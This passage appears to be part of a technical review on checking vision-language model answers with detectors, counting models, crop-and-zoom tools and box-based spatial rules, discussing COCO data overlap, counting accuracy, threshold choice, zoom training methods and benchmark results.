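Chen and colleagues' example with the two bowls comes from val2014, a part of COCO, the standard collection of photos with boxes drawn by people. Lei and colleagues (2025), in *YOLOv13*, trained their detector on another part, train2017. Despite the different names, the two overlap heavily. The software company Voxel51 lists the sizes in *coco 2014* and *coco 2017*:

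| Version | Training images | Validation images | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO 2014 | 82,783 | 40,504 | 123,287 |
| COCO 2017 | 118,287 | 5,000 | 123,287 |

The 2014 and 2017 versions of COCO contain the same photos, divided differently. Only 5,000 of them are outside train2017, so the detector's training data includes at least 35,504 of the 40,504 images in val2014, or 88%. It also includes at least 94% of the 2014 training set. YOLOv13x had therefore already trained on most of the test photos, with the correct boxes, unless most of PhD's photos come from those 5,000.

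This probably makes both the detector's score and the combined score of 81.3% higher than they would be on new photos. The VLMs may have had an advantage too, since Liu and colleagues chose COCO photos so that a model's errors could not be blamed on unfamiliar images. But a VLM trained on a photo with a caption has learned less about the number of cups than a detector trained on the same photo with a box around each cup.

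The reference answers may also be wrong. PhD takes its questions from an older dataset, which Kafle and Kanan (2017), in *An Analysis of Visual Question Answering Algorithms*, built partly by counting COCO's annotations. Those annotations can be incomplete. According to *THRONE* (2024), a benchmark for invented objects, COCO guarantees only that a photo with many books has at least one book with a box. If annotators boxed 12 of 30 books, the reference answer may be 12, and a detector trained on such boxes may well give the same number. Some of the detector's measured accuracy may therefore come from matching COCO's annotations rather than counting the objects correctly.

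The questions are also fairly easy. Kafle and Kanan counted COCO annotations only for objects covering at least 2,000 pixels (about 45 by 45), kept the counts between 1 and 16, and found that "two" was the answer to over 35% of their counting questions. If PhD has a similar mix, it contains few tiny objects and few crowds. The improvement from detections is still believable because it appeared in four VLMs, but its size on new photos is unknown. A fair test would use photos from outside COCO, or at least the 5,000 images that the detector did not train on.

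### How often an exact count is right

Even with this advantage, YOLOv13x scored only 72.8%, and its exact counts were probably right less often than that. Suppose the detector's count is correct in a share p of the images, and in a share q it is wrong but happens to equal the false number in the question. For each image there is one question with the true number and one with a false number. If the program simply compares numbers, it answers the first correctly with probability p and the other with probability 1 − q:

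accuracy = (p + 1 − q) / 2

An accuracy of 72.8% means that p − q = 0.456. The count was therefore exactly right in between 46% of images, if no wrong count matched the false number, and 73%, if every wrong count did.

The formula also implies that a strict comparison of counts produces many more false alarms than misses, the opposite of a lenient judge. The check rejects a true claim whenever the detector's count is wrong, but it accepts a false claim only if the detector and the answer under review give the same wrong number.

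Exact counts are hard because a single error anywhere in the picture is enough to spoil them. Take a detector with a recall of 0.95 and an average of 0.2 false detections per image. If the errors are independent, the chance of a count without any error for k objects is

0.95^k × e^(−0.2)

where the second factor, about 0.82, is the chance of no false detection. The last column adds the lucky cases in which a false detection makes up for a missed object:

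| Objects in the image | No errors at all | Correct number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 79% |
| 3 | 70% | 72% |
| 5 | 63% | 67% |
| 10 | 49% | 54% |
| 20 | 29% | 36% |

A detector with 95% recall counts ten objects correctly only about half the time. To be right 90% of the time, it would need 99% recall and no false detections.

In real photos the errors are not independent. Many of the missed objects may be in one dark or crowded picture, with none in most of the others. At the same average recall, easy pictures would then have correct counts more often than the table suggests, and hard pictures less often.

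Accepting any claim within one of the detector's count removes most of the check's value, because a VLM's wrong counts are often off by one. With ten objects in the picture, the detector's count is within one of the truth 92% of the time, so the true claim would pass 92% of the time, but the false claim "there are nine" would pass 88% of the time. A margin makes more sense for claims like "about fifty people", whose wording already allows some error.

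### Choosing the threshold

Chen and colleagues also lowered GroundCount's confidence threshold from 0.5 to 0.3. The VLMs then received more detections, including more false ones, and every model's accuracy fell, by 1.3 to 16.9 points. Molmo2 dropped to 58.0% and Ovis2.5 to 66.3%, well below their scores without detections. The longer lists also slowed the VLMs by 4.1 to 55.0 seconds compared with no list.

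They conclude that precision matters much more than recall for this purpose. That goes a little further than the evidence, since they compared only two thresholds, and at 0.7 the missing objects might have done just as much harm. The result also concerns VLMs that have to work through a list within 1,024 tokens, so some of the longer answers may have been cut off. A program that only counts boxes doesn't have that problem, and its best threshold may be different.

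The best threshold also differs between detectors, because their scores are on different scales. The tests described here use a threshold of 0.5 to count objects with YOLOv13x and SAM 3, while *CountGD++* (Amini-Naieni and Zisserman, 2025) uses 0.23 for a model built on Grounding DINO. At 0.5, that model would probably miss many real objects.

The practical solution is to choose the threshold on a sample of images with known counts, of the same type the judge will see. The detector only has to run once, with a very low threshold, and the saved scores can then be used to compute how many counts would be right at each higher threshold. With 200 images and an accuracy around 80%, the standard error is almost 3 points, so a small difference in accuracy between two thresholds doesn't show that one is better. If the sample is large enough, it is worth choosing separate thresholds for classes that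 behave differently, such as people and forks.

It also helps to check whether the counts tend to be too high or too low. A threshold that is too high makes the count too low nearly every time, and a model trained on such checks would learn to understate its counts.

### Why counts go wrong

Occlusion, where one object hides part of another, can cause an undercount in two ways. The partly hidden object shows fewer of its typical features, so it gets a lower score and may fall below the threshold. If the detector does find it, its box overlaps the front object's box, and NMS may delete it. In the example with the bowls, both boxes survived, with scores of 0.95 and 0.82. A stack of bowls would be much harder, and it isn't obvious how many of them even a person could count.

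People in crowds appear small and partly hide one another. On ShanghaiTech, a set of crowd photos with up to 2,256 people each, Amini-Naieni and Zisserman report that Grounding DINO's counts were off by an average of 394.9 people in the denser half and 58.3 in the other. Some models also have a fixed limit on detections. CountGD++ processes at most 900 candidates in one pass, so it can count a larger crowd only if the image is cut into pieces.

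Even a detector that works perfectly may count reflections and pictures of objects, such as a second cup in a mirror or a third person in a portrait on the wall. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) mentions the portrait as a case where its annotators could reasonably disagree about whether to mark the person. The portrait shouldn't count towards "there are two people in the room", but it probably should count towards "the picture shows three faces". No threshold can settle this, but a VLM can look at each box with its surroundings and identify the reflections, although this means relying on the VLM's perception again.

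When a detector doesn't support a class, its output can look as if the image contains no such objects. YOLOv13x can detect 80 classes, and "pillow" isn't one of them. A program that searches its output for pillows will always find zero, and if it treats this as a count, it will reject every true claim that an image contains pillows. The program should first check whether the class is on the detector's list, as Pelican does, and otherwise switch tools or mark the claim as unchecked. Substituting a similar class is also risky, since a search for cups may miss mugs or include bowls.

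VLMs rely most on what they expect when they count parts of objects, such as legs, fingers and the stripes of a logo, so an independent count would be particularly useful there. COCO has no classes for these parts. An open-vocabulary detector can search for an animal's legs with the term "leg", but it may also return the legs of a table or draw one box around two legs that are close together. Cropping to the animal first removes the table legs but doesn't stop the detector from boxing two legs as one. A segmenter is better suited to thin, crossing shapes because it marks pixels, but it is still worth having a person check a result such as a fifth leg on a puma.

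Finally, the claim may leave the unit unclear. A pair of shoes could count as one or two, and a bunch of bananas as one or six. How a detector counts them depends on how annotators drew the boxes in its training data. Pipelines can avoid some of these conflicts by rewriting "a pair of shoes" as "two shoes" when they split the answer into claims. This doesn't help when an answer describes three bunches as "three bananas", and a false alarm may then be the fair result.

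### Segmenters that search for a phrase

SAM 3, the segmenter inside Kestrel, searches for objects that match a short phrase such as "striped cat". Meta trained it on a dataset with 4 million different phrases, including many for things that are absent from the image but easily confused with something in it. This training should help prevent false detections like the pillows in Pelican's tests.

On COCO's 80 classes this makes little difference, and SAM 3 is about as accurate as the best detectors. On Meta's own benchmark of unusual phrases, SAM 3 scores 55.7, compared with 24.5 for the better version of the detector OWLv2, 14.4 for Gemini 2.5, 3.4 for a small version of Grounding DINO and 74.0 for people. The score combines how well a model recognises whether a phrase applies to the image with how well it locates the objects. The benchmark ignores detections with confidence below 0.5, which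 lowers the results of models that generally give low confidence scores, so Grounding DINO might do better with a more suitable threshold.

Carion and colleagues also tested exact counts on two sets of photos, with two to ten objects per image:

| Model | CountBench (487 images) | PixMo-Count (529 images) |
|---|---|---|
| SAM 3 | 93.8% | 86.2% |
| Molmo-72B | 92.4% | 88.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | 78.2% |
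| Qwen2-VL-72B | 86.7% | 63.7% |
| DINO-X (detector) | 82.9% | 85.0% |

On CountBench, SAM 3 leads Gemini 2.5 Pro by about seven images. Its lead is much clearer on PixMo-Count, where the only model ahead of it is Molmo, built by the dataset's developers. These VLMs are from 2024 and 2025. The best VLMs of 2026 exceed 90% on Roboflow's counting benchmark, so SAM 3 may no longer count better than they do. But SAM 3 also marks which objects it counted, and on a fast GPU it processes an image with more than 100 objects in 30 milliseconds.

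SAM 3 reaches these figures only if a later step removes overlapping masks. Given the phrase "duck" and a photo of several ducks, it may mark each duck and also the whole group, which adds one to the count. Ordinary NMS compares masks by IoU and doesn't remove the extra mask. If the group covers 10,000 pixels and one duck 1,000, their IoU is 0.1. Carion and colleagues instead divide the shared area by the area of the smaller mask. The duck lies entirely inside the group, so this value is 1, above their limit of 0.5, and the program deletes one of the two masks. With an earlier version of SAM 3, this change raised accuracy from 84.8% to 94.0% on CountBench and from 76.9% to 86.3% on PixMo-Count.

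Deleting detections that lie inside another detection works for masks but would be a bad idea for boxes. The box of a child standing in front of an adult can lie completely inside the adult's box, so the program would delete a real person from the count. Their masks hardly overlap, because each marks only the pixels where that person is visible.

Counting accuracy depends almost as much on another setting, SAM 3's estimate of whether the phrase applies to the image at all. SAM 3 normally multiplies every object's score by this estimate. This helps when the object is absent, but it lowered CountBench accuracy from 94.0% to 89.3%, presumably because it pushed some real objects below the threshold. Carion and colleagues turn it off for counting, but both benchmarks contain only images in which the object is present. A judge also has to check claims about absent objects, so it would make sense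 to use the estimate when checking whether an object exists and turn it off when counting.

### Models built for counting

Some models are trained specifically to count dozens or hundreds of objects. *CountGD* (Amini-Naieni, Han and Zisserman, 2024) extends Grounding DINO so that users can describe the object in words, draw boxes around a few examples in the image, or do both. Examples help when a word is too vague for the detector, but an automated judge has nobody to draw the boxes.

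CountGD++, its successor, finds its own examples. It searches for the phrase once, takes the boxes with the highest scores (usually three), and searches again with these as examples. On FSCD-147, a test set of photos with mostly repeated objects, this reduced the average error from 16.55 objects to 10.29. Adding a synthetic picture of the object, made by an image generator, reduced it to 8.39. On the same images, Grounding DINO was off by 54.16 and OWLv2 by 41.83. In the denser crowds of ShanghaiTech, CountGD++ was off by 116.0 people, less than a third of Grounding DINO's error.

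The other new feature is a description of what not to count. The model counts a candidate only if its similarity to the wanted object is above the threshold and greater than its similarity to every unwanted one. A search for cups could then exclude bowls. On microscope images with 11 to 33 blood cells, where red and white cells are both round, naming and showing the other type of cell cut the average error from 11.56 to 1.73. But the test specified which other types of object were in the image. A judge wouldn't have that information in advance and would have to use the scene or earlier mistakes to guess what the detector will confuse with a cup.

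Amini-Naieni and Zisserman also found that CountGD++ counted far better than two VLMs, but both were weak baselines, so this comparison is less informative than the one with detectors. One was the image-generating version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which sometimes refused to count and got a zero for it. The other was a 7-billion-parameter Molmo whose training covered counts only up to 40 objects.

An average error of 8.39 is still far too large to confirm an exact number. The average covers images with very different counts, so a few dense images can contribute most of the error. CountGD doesn't predict its own errors, which Amini-Naieni, Han and Zisserman list as a limitation, so a user can't tell from its output which images those are. A count of 190 is useful evidence for "about 200 people", but not even a count of 200 is useful evidence for "exactly 200 people".

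SAM 3 was scored on exact matches for at most ten objects, while CountGD++ was scored on average error for images with up to thousands, so we can't tell from these results which model is better in the range between. SAM 3 is more convenient for everyday claims about a handful of objects, since it accepts almost any noun and has been tested on exact counts. A closed-vocabulary detector like YOLOv13x is enough for common classes if speed matters. CountGD++ is worth its second pass when a claim is about a crowd or when the picture contains look-alikes that somebody can name.

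## Finding small objects by cropping and zooming

VLMs and detectors usually shrink a large photo before they process it, so they can miss small objects. Suppose a street photo measures 4,000 by 3,000 pixels and contains a road sign that measures 40 by 40 pixels. If a VLM resizes the photo's long side to 1,000 pixels, the sign shrinks to 10 by 10 pixels, which is smaller than one 14-pixel patch.

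In crop-and-zoom, a program instead cuts a region of 1,000 by 750 pixels out of the original photo and shows it to the VLM at full size. The sign is still 40 pixels across and spans almost three patches in each direction, so the VLM receives 1,600 pixels of it instead of 100. The crop takes no more computing time than the shrunken photo, since both measure 1,000 by 750. But the crop shows only a sixteenth of the scene, so the technique depends on choosing a region that contains the sign.

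### What a zoom adds

Zooming often helps a VLM even when it adds no new detail, as Ge, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?* They collected questions that three open VLMs got wrong on a shrunken image but right after seeing an enlarged crop of the correct region. In the harshest setting, the shrunken image had 17 times fewer pixels than the original, close to the factor of 16 in the road-sign example. They then enlarged the same region of the shrunken image, which added no detail. This corrected 47% to 73% of the errors, depending on the model and benchmark, while enlarging a random region corrected 1% to 3%. Much of the detail had survived the shrinking, but the VLMs could use it only when it covered more patches.

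Original pixels matter most for text. In the harshest setting, correcting about 50% of the errors on text in photos required the original pixels, compared with 23% on V* Bench, a test with small objects. When Ge and colleagues also tried stronger enlargements, these shares fell to 27–35% for text and 6–17% for V* Bench.

Objects became easier to recognise until they were 6 to 12 times as wide as in the shrunken image, whereas text stopped improving at about 4 times. Enlarging crops beyond full size helped further with objects, and doubling their width and height corrected another 8 to 27 percentage points of the errors. A full-size crop makes the road sign only 4 times as wide as in the shrunken photo, so cutting out 500 by 375 pixels and doubling the width and height would probably work better, although this crop covers only a quarter of the area.

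In all these tests, Ge and colleagues took the correct region from human annotations. When the VLMs had to mark the region themselves on the most heavily shrunken images, their box covered the target in only 19% to 62% of questions.

### Choosing where to look

The simplest method is a fixed grid. A program cuts the photo into equal crops and passes each one to a VLM or detector. This works without guessing where the object is, but it means checking 16 crops for the road-sign photo, or more if the crops overlap.

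Guided search tries the likely places first. *V** (Wu and Xie, 2023) describes SEAL, a system in which a VLM first tries to answer the question and names the objects it cannot find. A search model then looks for each one in the whole image. If that fails, a language model suggests where the object would usually be (a road sign next to a road, for example), and the search divides the image and starts with the parts that fit the suggestion. SEAL stores the regions it finds with the overall scene, and the VLM uses both to answer.

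ZoomEye searches the image as a tree, with the whole image as the root and smaller regions, such as quarters, as branches that divide again. The VLM estimates how likely each region is to contain what the question needs. The search opens the most promising region and continues until the VLM is confident that it can answer. If a branch turns up nothing useful, the search returns to the next best region. Quartering the road-sign photo twice gives crops of 1,000 by 750 pixels. If the VLM's estimates are perfect, the search examines the four quarters and then the four parts of one quarter, for a total of eight crops. In the worst case it examines 20, more than a plain grid requires.

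Other VLMs learn to choose their own crops through reinforcement learning. They all follow roughly the same loop:

1. The VLM receives the image and the question and reasons about them in text.
2. It writes down the coordinates of a box.
3. A program cuts this box out of the original image, enlarges it and returns it as a new image.
4. The VLM asks for another crop or gives its answer.

Training rewards correct final answers, typically with GRPO. DeepEyes learns this way from the start, with a bonus for correct answers that used the tool. Pixel Reasoner and Mini-o3 first imitate worked examples of zooming. Their habits differ a lot. According to Dong, Sahin and colleagues, in *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning*, Pixel Reasoner averaged 0.8 tool calls per question during training, DeepEyes 1.0 and Mini-o3 5.5. (Developers can train judges to zoom as well, as with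 ARM-Thinker, but the models here answer questions rather than grade answers.)

A reward for the final answer says nothing about whether the crop was any good. Dong and colleagues' method, ToolsRL, therefore trains in two stages. The first rewards only correct use of the tools and the second only correct answers. For zooming, the first stage compares the crop with a box that annotators drew around the object:

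score = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + 0.1 × FP + FN)

TP is the number of object pixels inside the crop, FP the number of other pixels inside it, and FN the number of object pixels outside it. The factor of 0.1 keeps the penalty for extra background small. A crop of 100 by 100 pixels around the whole road sign scores 0.79, while a crop containing exactly half the sign and nothing else scores 0.67. Without the factor, the larger crop would score only 0.28, and the model would learn to crop so tightly that it risks cutting objects in half.

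Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *TACO*, reward each tool call for its effect on the answer instead. The name stands for Tool-Augmented Credit Optimization. During training, the model has to give a short answer just before the call and another after it has seen the crop and reasoned about it. A correct answer counts as +1 and a wrong one as −1, and the value of the call is the second score minus the first:

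| Before the call | After the call | Value | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | +2 | Credit goes to the whole sequence |
| Correct | Wrong | −2 | Blame goes to the call and the reasoning after it |
| Correct | Correct | 0 | Credit for the answer goes to the reasoning before the call |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | The call gets no blame, so the model keeps trying on hard questions |

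This comparison can reward a call even when the crop showed nothing useful, because the second answer also benefits from the extra reasoning. *When Should a VLM Look?* (2026) corrects for this by also replacing the crop with random patches of the same size. It rewards a call only if the real crop does better than both the random patches and an immediate answer.

### Scores with and without zoom

Most of these methods have published results on two benchmarks, V* Bench and HR-Bench. V* Bench, from Wu and Xie, has 191 multiple-choice questions about an attribute of a small object or the relative position of two objects, in photos that average about 4 megapixels. HR-Bench has 4K and 8K versions, and the 8K images average 39 megapixels. Its questions are about either a single object or several objects in different parts of the image.

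In *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran the same trained models with and without their zoom tool. The five models below each have 7 or 8 billion parameters. Thyme zooms by writing code, and Qwen3-VL is a general vision-language model whose training included zooming.

| Model | V* Bench, without → with zoom | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% → 91.1% | 78.9% → 83.9% | 75.7% → 79.5% |
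| Mini-o3 | 82.3% → 87.8% | 72.0% → 76.8% | 67.4% → 73.2% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2% → 84.8% | 74.4% → 74.0% | 64.0% → 68.2% |
| DeepEyes | 83.3% → 83.3% | 76.4% → 75.0% | 72.6% → 72.0% |
| Thyme | 80.2% → 83.2% | 74.7% → 78.3% | 68.2% → 73.0% |

The effect of zooming ranges from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 6.9. Papers that introduce new methods report much larger gains, but they compare a trained model that zooms with an untrained model that doesn't. TACO raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 76.4% to 89.6% on V* Bench and from 65.3% to 81.6% on HR-Bench 8K. ToolsRL reached 92.5% and 73.2% from the same starting model. In Dong and colleagues' tests, a version trained only on final answers averaged 91.3% on V* Bench, so the zoom reward added little. The reward helped more on VisualProbe, a harder search benchmark, where it raised accuracy from 41.9% to 46.5%.

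Small differences in V* Bench scores between papers mean little. Wang and colleagues report 83.3% for DeepEyes, Feng and colleagues report 85.6%, and Dong and colleagues report 89.8%. One question is worth half a point, so TACO's lead of 0.9 points over the next best model in its comparison amounts to less than two questions. Feng and colleagues also list GPT-5 at 72.5%, but *ViRA* (2026) points out that such comparisons nearly always give proprietary models a single view and no zoom tool.

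Large models with a zoom tool have almost solved V* Bench. In *VisualNeedle*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, which scored between 91.6% and 97.4%. When they replaced every crop with a black rectangle but left the whole image visible, the models still scored between 75.9% and 87.4%, so most of the benchmark's questions can be answered without zooming.

VisualNeedle, their own harder benchmark, has 300 questions about crowded scenes such as shelves, maps and streets. In 99% of the questions, the target takes up at most 1% of the image.

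| Model | V* Bench, black crops | V* Bench, real crops | VisualNeedle, no zoom | VisualNeedle, real crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.3% | 97.4% | 16.3% | 56.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.9% | 97.4% | 14.3% | 31.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 82.7% | 93.2% | 10.8% | 19.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 85.3% | 92.7% | 8.3% | 11.4% |

A majority vote of three people scored 63%. The task requires zooming, but models with nearly equal scores on V* Bench differ greatly in how well they search. GPT-5.4 made about 11 calls per question, three times as many as Gemini 3.1 Pro, but did much worse. These models date from early 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may well have closed some of the gap.

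Black crops can also confuse a model, so the black-crop results can't replace a test without tools. On HR-Bench, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.5% with the full image and black crops, less than the 42.5% it scored with only the text of the question.

### Whether the crop changes the answer

Zooming can make a judge's answers easier to check as well as more accurate. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) notes that an explicit crop shows which region an answer is based on, so a person can check it. This only works if the model used the crop to reach its answer.

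Wang and colleagues tested this by returning a random part of the image instead of the region the model had selected. On V* Bench, DeepEyes scored 83.8% with random crops, half a point more than with real ones. Thyme lost 1.0 point and Pixel Reasoner 2.1. The content of the crops therefore contributed little to these three models' accuracy, at least on this benchmark. Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 91.1% to 30.4% and Mini-o3 from 87.8% to 23.6%. Both models often detected that the crop was not the one they had selected and made new calls until they ran out, which exaggerates the drop. But their accuracy stayed well below normal even when Wang and colleagues forced them to answer at the limit.

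Wang and colleagues also measured the effect of individual calls by comparing how much a real crop and a random crop moved the model towards the correct option. The difference was less than one percentage point for 81% of DeepEyes's calls and 56% of Qwen3-VL-8B's. Qwen3-VL-8B made 64% of its calls when it already strongly favoured the correct answer, which left little room for improvement. By the researchers' criteria, it used its crops effectively on only 21% of the questions, and these accounted for its entire gain from zooming.

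Training with a zoom tool may mostly improve the model's ordinary perception. In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested two models throughout their training, with and without the tool. They attribute only 30% of the change in Qwen2.5-VL and 22% in Qwen3-VL to the tool. Tested without zoom, Qwen2.5-VL reached 64.4% accuracy after training without any tool and 63.6% after training with the zoom tool.

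Part of the effect may also come from the text around a tool call. *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels* (2026) took 1,000 training examples for DeepEyesV2, the successor of DeepEyes, and gave Gemini 3 Flash the question with the model's initial reasoning and cropping code, but no image. Gemini answered about as accurately as it did with the original image. If a model describes what it expects to find before it crops, the crop may add little.

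Adding a zoom tool to a model that has never trained with one can lower its accuracy. Before Ma and colleagues' training, the tool lowered Qwen2.5-VL's average accuracy from 48.4% to 42.2%, but raised that of Qwen3-VL, which could already use the tool, from 53.0% to 61.2%. Yet Ge and colleagues corrected many of Qwen2.5-VL's errors by showing it the right crop. Letting a program or detector choose the crops therefore seems better than giving the tool to a judge without zoom training. Repeating a sample of verdicts with random crops is also an easy check. If the verdicts don't change, the judge either saw enough in the whole image or ignored the crops, and in both cases it would be wrong to present the crop as the reason for the verdict.

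### Presence and absence

One crop can prove that a photo contains an object, such as a road sign, if it shows the object clearly, but confirming the claim "there is no road sign" requires searching the whole photo.

If the same 1,000 by 750 pixel crops overlap by 25%, a sign on the edge of one crop lies completely inside another. Each crop starts 750 pixels to the right of the previous one, so the columns start at 0, 750, 1,500, 2,250 and 3,000. The same calculation gives five rows, for a total of 25 crops to cover the photo.

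More looks also mean more chances for a mistake. If each look at an empty crop wrongly finds a sign 2% of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false find is

1 − 0.98^25 = 0.40

The check would then reject 40% of the true claims that there is no sign, and accept 40% of the false claims that there is one. To keep both rates at 5%, each look could falsely find a sign only 0.2% of the time. In real photos, false finds probably cluster in images with many sign-like things, such as posters and shop fronts, so fewer images would be affected, but those would be hard to check correctly.

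Checking every find again with a second tool would reduce false finds. If the second tool is also wrong 2% of the time, independently of the first, the chance of a false find in the whole image drops to about 1%. Running the same VLM again would help much less, because it would probably make the same mistake. A second check will also sometimes reject a real sign. If each tool recognises a real sign 90% of the time, both do so only 81% of the time.

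Guided search and learned zooming are much better suited to confirming that an object is present than that it is absent. They examine fewer regions by going to likely places and stopping when they find something. When they find nothing, most of the image may still be unexamined. A model that makes one zoom call sees at most a sixteenth of the road-sign photo at full size and judges the rest from the shrunken version. A search based on typical places also reaches an object in an unusual place last. High scores on V* Bench don't show that a method can confirm absence, because the benchmark's questions are about objects that are in the picture.

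A pipeline should record which parts of the image it has examined and at what size, because a search that stops early without finding the object leaves the claim of absence unchecked. Even a complete search can miss very small objects. A sign 5 pixels wide in the original may be unrecognisable in any crop, so 25 empty crops support at most the claim that there is no sign above a certain size.

### Errors that cropping adds

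The most common error is probably cropping the wrong region. Ma and colleagues examined 99 cases in which, after training, Qwen2.5-VL zoomed but still answered wrongly. The crop missed the target in 52 of them. In 37 it showed enough for a person to answer correctly, and in the remaining 10 the target was still too small or unclear. The model also failed to zoom when it should have in 82 of a sample of 100 wrong answers given without zooming.

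The size of the crop matters as well as its position. According to *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025), DeepEyes often crops too tightly to include enough information, while Pixel Reasoner includes a lot of irrelevant background.

Tight crops also lose context. A crop of one red cup cannot show whether it is the cup on the left, the largest cup or the only one. Consistent with this, Dong and colleagues found that ZoomEye raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on HR-Bench 8K from 78.8% to 88.5% for questions about single objects but lowered it from 51.8% to 50.0% for questions about several objects. Showing the whole image next to the crop, with the crop's position marked, should prevent some of these errors. But removing context can also help. Ge and colleagues found that just hiding everything outside the target region corrected 23% to 38% of the object errors that zooming could fix.

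A crop can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. On VisualNeedle, zooming corrected 129 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers and made 15 correct ones wrong. For Qwen3-VL-235B, it corrected 26 and made 17 wrong, which offset most of the gain.

Grids cause particular trouble for counts. The 25 overlapping crops have 1.56 times the area of the photo, so ten tiny cups scattered evenly across it would give a total of about 16 if a program simply added up the counts. A cup on a border may also appear as two halves. With a detector, the program can correct this in four steps:

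1. Convert each box to its position in the full photo by adding the position of the crop's top-left corner. A cup at 900 pixels in one crop and at 150 in the next, which starts 750 pixels further right, is then at 900 in both.
2. Discard boxes that touch an inner edge of a crop, since a small object cut off there appears whole in a neighbouring crop.
3. Remove the remaining duplicates with NMS.
4. Take large objects from the shrunken photo instead. Anything wider than the 250-pixel overlap may be cut in every crop, but it is still over 60 pixels wide in the shrunken version.

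None of this works if the VLM returns only a count for each crop, because the program can't identify which cups were counted twice.

Finally, enlargement can lead a model to invent details. Ordinary enlargement calculates new pixels from their neighbours, so a sign 10 pixels wide becomes a smooth blob at 80. A person would call the sign illegible, but VLMs seldom express uncertainty about blurred images and may output a word anyway. In Ge and colleagues' tests, enlarging text from the shrunken image 32 times instead of 8 lowered the share of corrected errors by 16 to 18 percentage points, though they did not examine whether the models made up words. AI upscalers are riskier because they can draw sharp letters that were never in the photo, and the judge would then be checking the upscaler's guess. Crops for a judge should come from the original file and be enlarged by ordinary means. If the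 writing is only a few pixels high in that file, the claim about what it says should be left unchecked.

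## Checking spatial relations with code

A detector returns each object's position as well as its label, so a program can check many spatial claims with arithmetic. To check "the cup is to the left of the laptop", it runs a detector and compares the coordinates of the two objects' boxes. Pelican has an LLM write new code for each claim, but there are few common relations, so it is safer to use a fixed function for each, tested once. Both approaches require a definition of "left of" in terms of pixels.

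### From boxes to a verdict

Four numbers give the positions of a box's left, top, right and bottom edges. Horizontal positions (x) increase to the right and vertical positions (y) increase downwards, so the higher of two objects has the smaller y. A program that assumes y increases upwards will swap "above" and "below".

The simplest rule, used by the VISOR metric from *Benchmarking Spatial Relationships in Text-to-Image Generation* (Gokhale, Palangi and colleagues, 2023), compares the centres of the boxes. VISOR's test set has 25,280 sentences that place one everyday object to the left of, to the right of, above or below another. An image generator draws the scene, OWL-ViT finds the objects, and the program accepts "left of" if the first object's centre is further left, even by one pixel. One of the two objects is nearly always further left, so a picture with both objects in random places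 passes about half the time. DALL-E 2 did little better, drawing both objects in 64% of its images and getting the relation right in 59% of those (Rezaei, Marioriyad and colleagues, *Why Settle for Mid*, 2025).

Some later rules require a minimum offset between the centres, so that a difference of a few pixels doesn't count. Some also limit how much the boxes may overlap, as T2I-CompBench, a 2023 benchmark, does for relations in depth.

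Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023), in *GenEval*, use a minimum offset that grows with the size of the objects. GenEval is a benchmark for image generators, and its prompts about position use the same four relations as VISOR. If objects A and B have centres (x_A, y_A) and (x_B, y_B), widths w_A and w_B, and heights h_A and h_B, the rule is:

```
x_B > x_A + c(w_A + w_B)  →  B is right of A
x_B < x_A - c(w_A + w_B)  →  B is left of A
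y_B > y_A + c(h_A + h_B)  →  B is below A
y_B < y_A - c(h_A + h_B)  →  B is above A
```

In the paper, the last line has ">" instead of "<". This must be a misprint, because an object far below A would then also count as above it. Ghosh and colleagues set c to 0.1, which gave the best agreement with human annotators.

Take a laptop with the box (150, 180, 450, 400) as A and a cup with the box (100, 200, 180, 280) as B:

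| | Laptop's centre and size | Cup's centre and size | Offset | Minimum offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | 300, width 300 | 140, width 80 | 160 to the left | 0.1 × 380 = 38 |
| Vertical | 290, height 220 | 240, height 80 | 50 upwards | 0.1 × 300 = 30 |

Both offsets exceed the minimum, so by this rule the cup is left of the laptop and above it. "Left of" is clearly right, but "above" is doubtful because the cup's box starts 20 pixels below the top of the laptop's box and ends 120 pixels above its bottom. This looks like a cup beside an open laptop, and few people would say the cup is above it.

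An object can be both above and to the left of another, as GenEval tells its annotators. But a judge that checks the claim "the cup is above the laptop" would accept it here, even though the cup's horizontal offset is more than three times its vertical one. One remedy is to require that the offset in the claimed direction be the larger of the two, so that only "left of" would pass. (The formulas above are the paper's, and a program based on them may add other conditions.) A limit on overlap wouldn't change the result, because the boxes share only 2,400 of the 70,000 pixels they cover together, an IoU of 0.03.

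On position prompts, GenEval's verdicts matched those of human annotators 82.3% of the time, while the annotators matched one another 79.7% of the time. But by GenEval's count, only 3% to 13% of the pictures from each source in the study had the right arrangement, so a check that rejected every picture would probably have matched the annotators' verdicts most of the time too. CLIPScore, which only measures the overall similarity of a text and an image, reached 79.0% agreement with one of the CLIP models that Ghosh and colleagues tried.

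If the picture contains several cups, the program also has to choose which to compare. The prompt "a cup to the left of a laptop" is satisfied if any cup is to the left of a laptop. The answer "the red cup is to the left of the laptop" is about a particular cup, so the program should find the red cup first and use only its box.

### Where flat geometry fails

Suppose a generator correctly draws a suitcase under a table. The table's box, say (100, 150, 500, 450), runs from the tabletop to the floor and so includes the empty space between the legs. The suitcase stands in that space, with the box (220, 240, 380, 450). Its centre is 45 pixels lower than the table's, but GenEval's rule for "below" requires more than 0.1 × (300 + 210) = 51 pixels, so the program rejects the picture.

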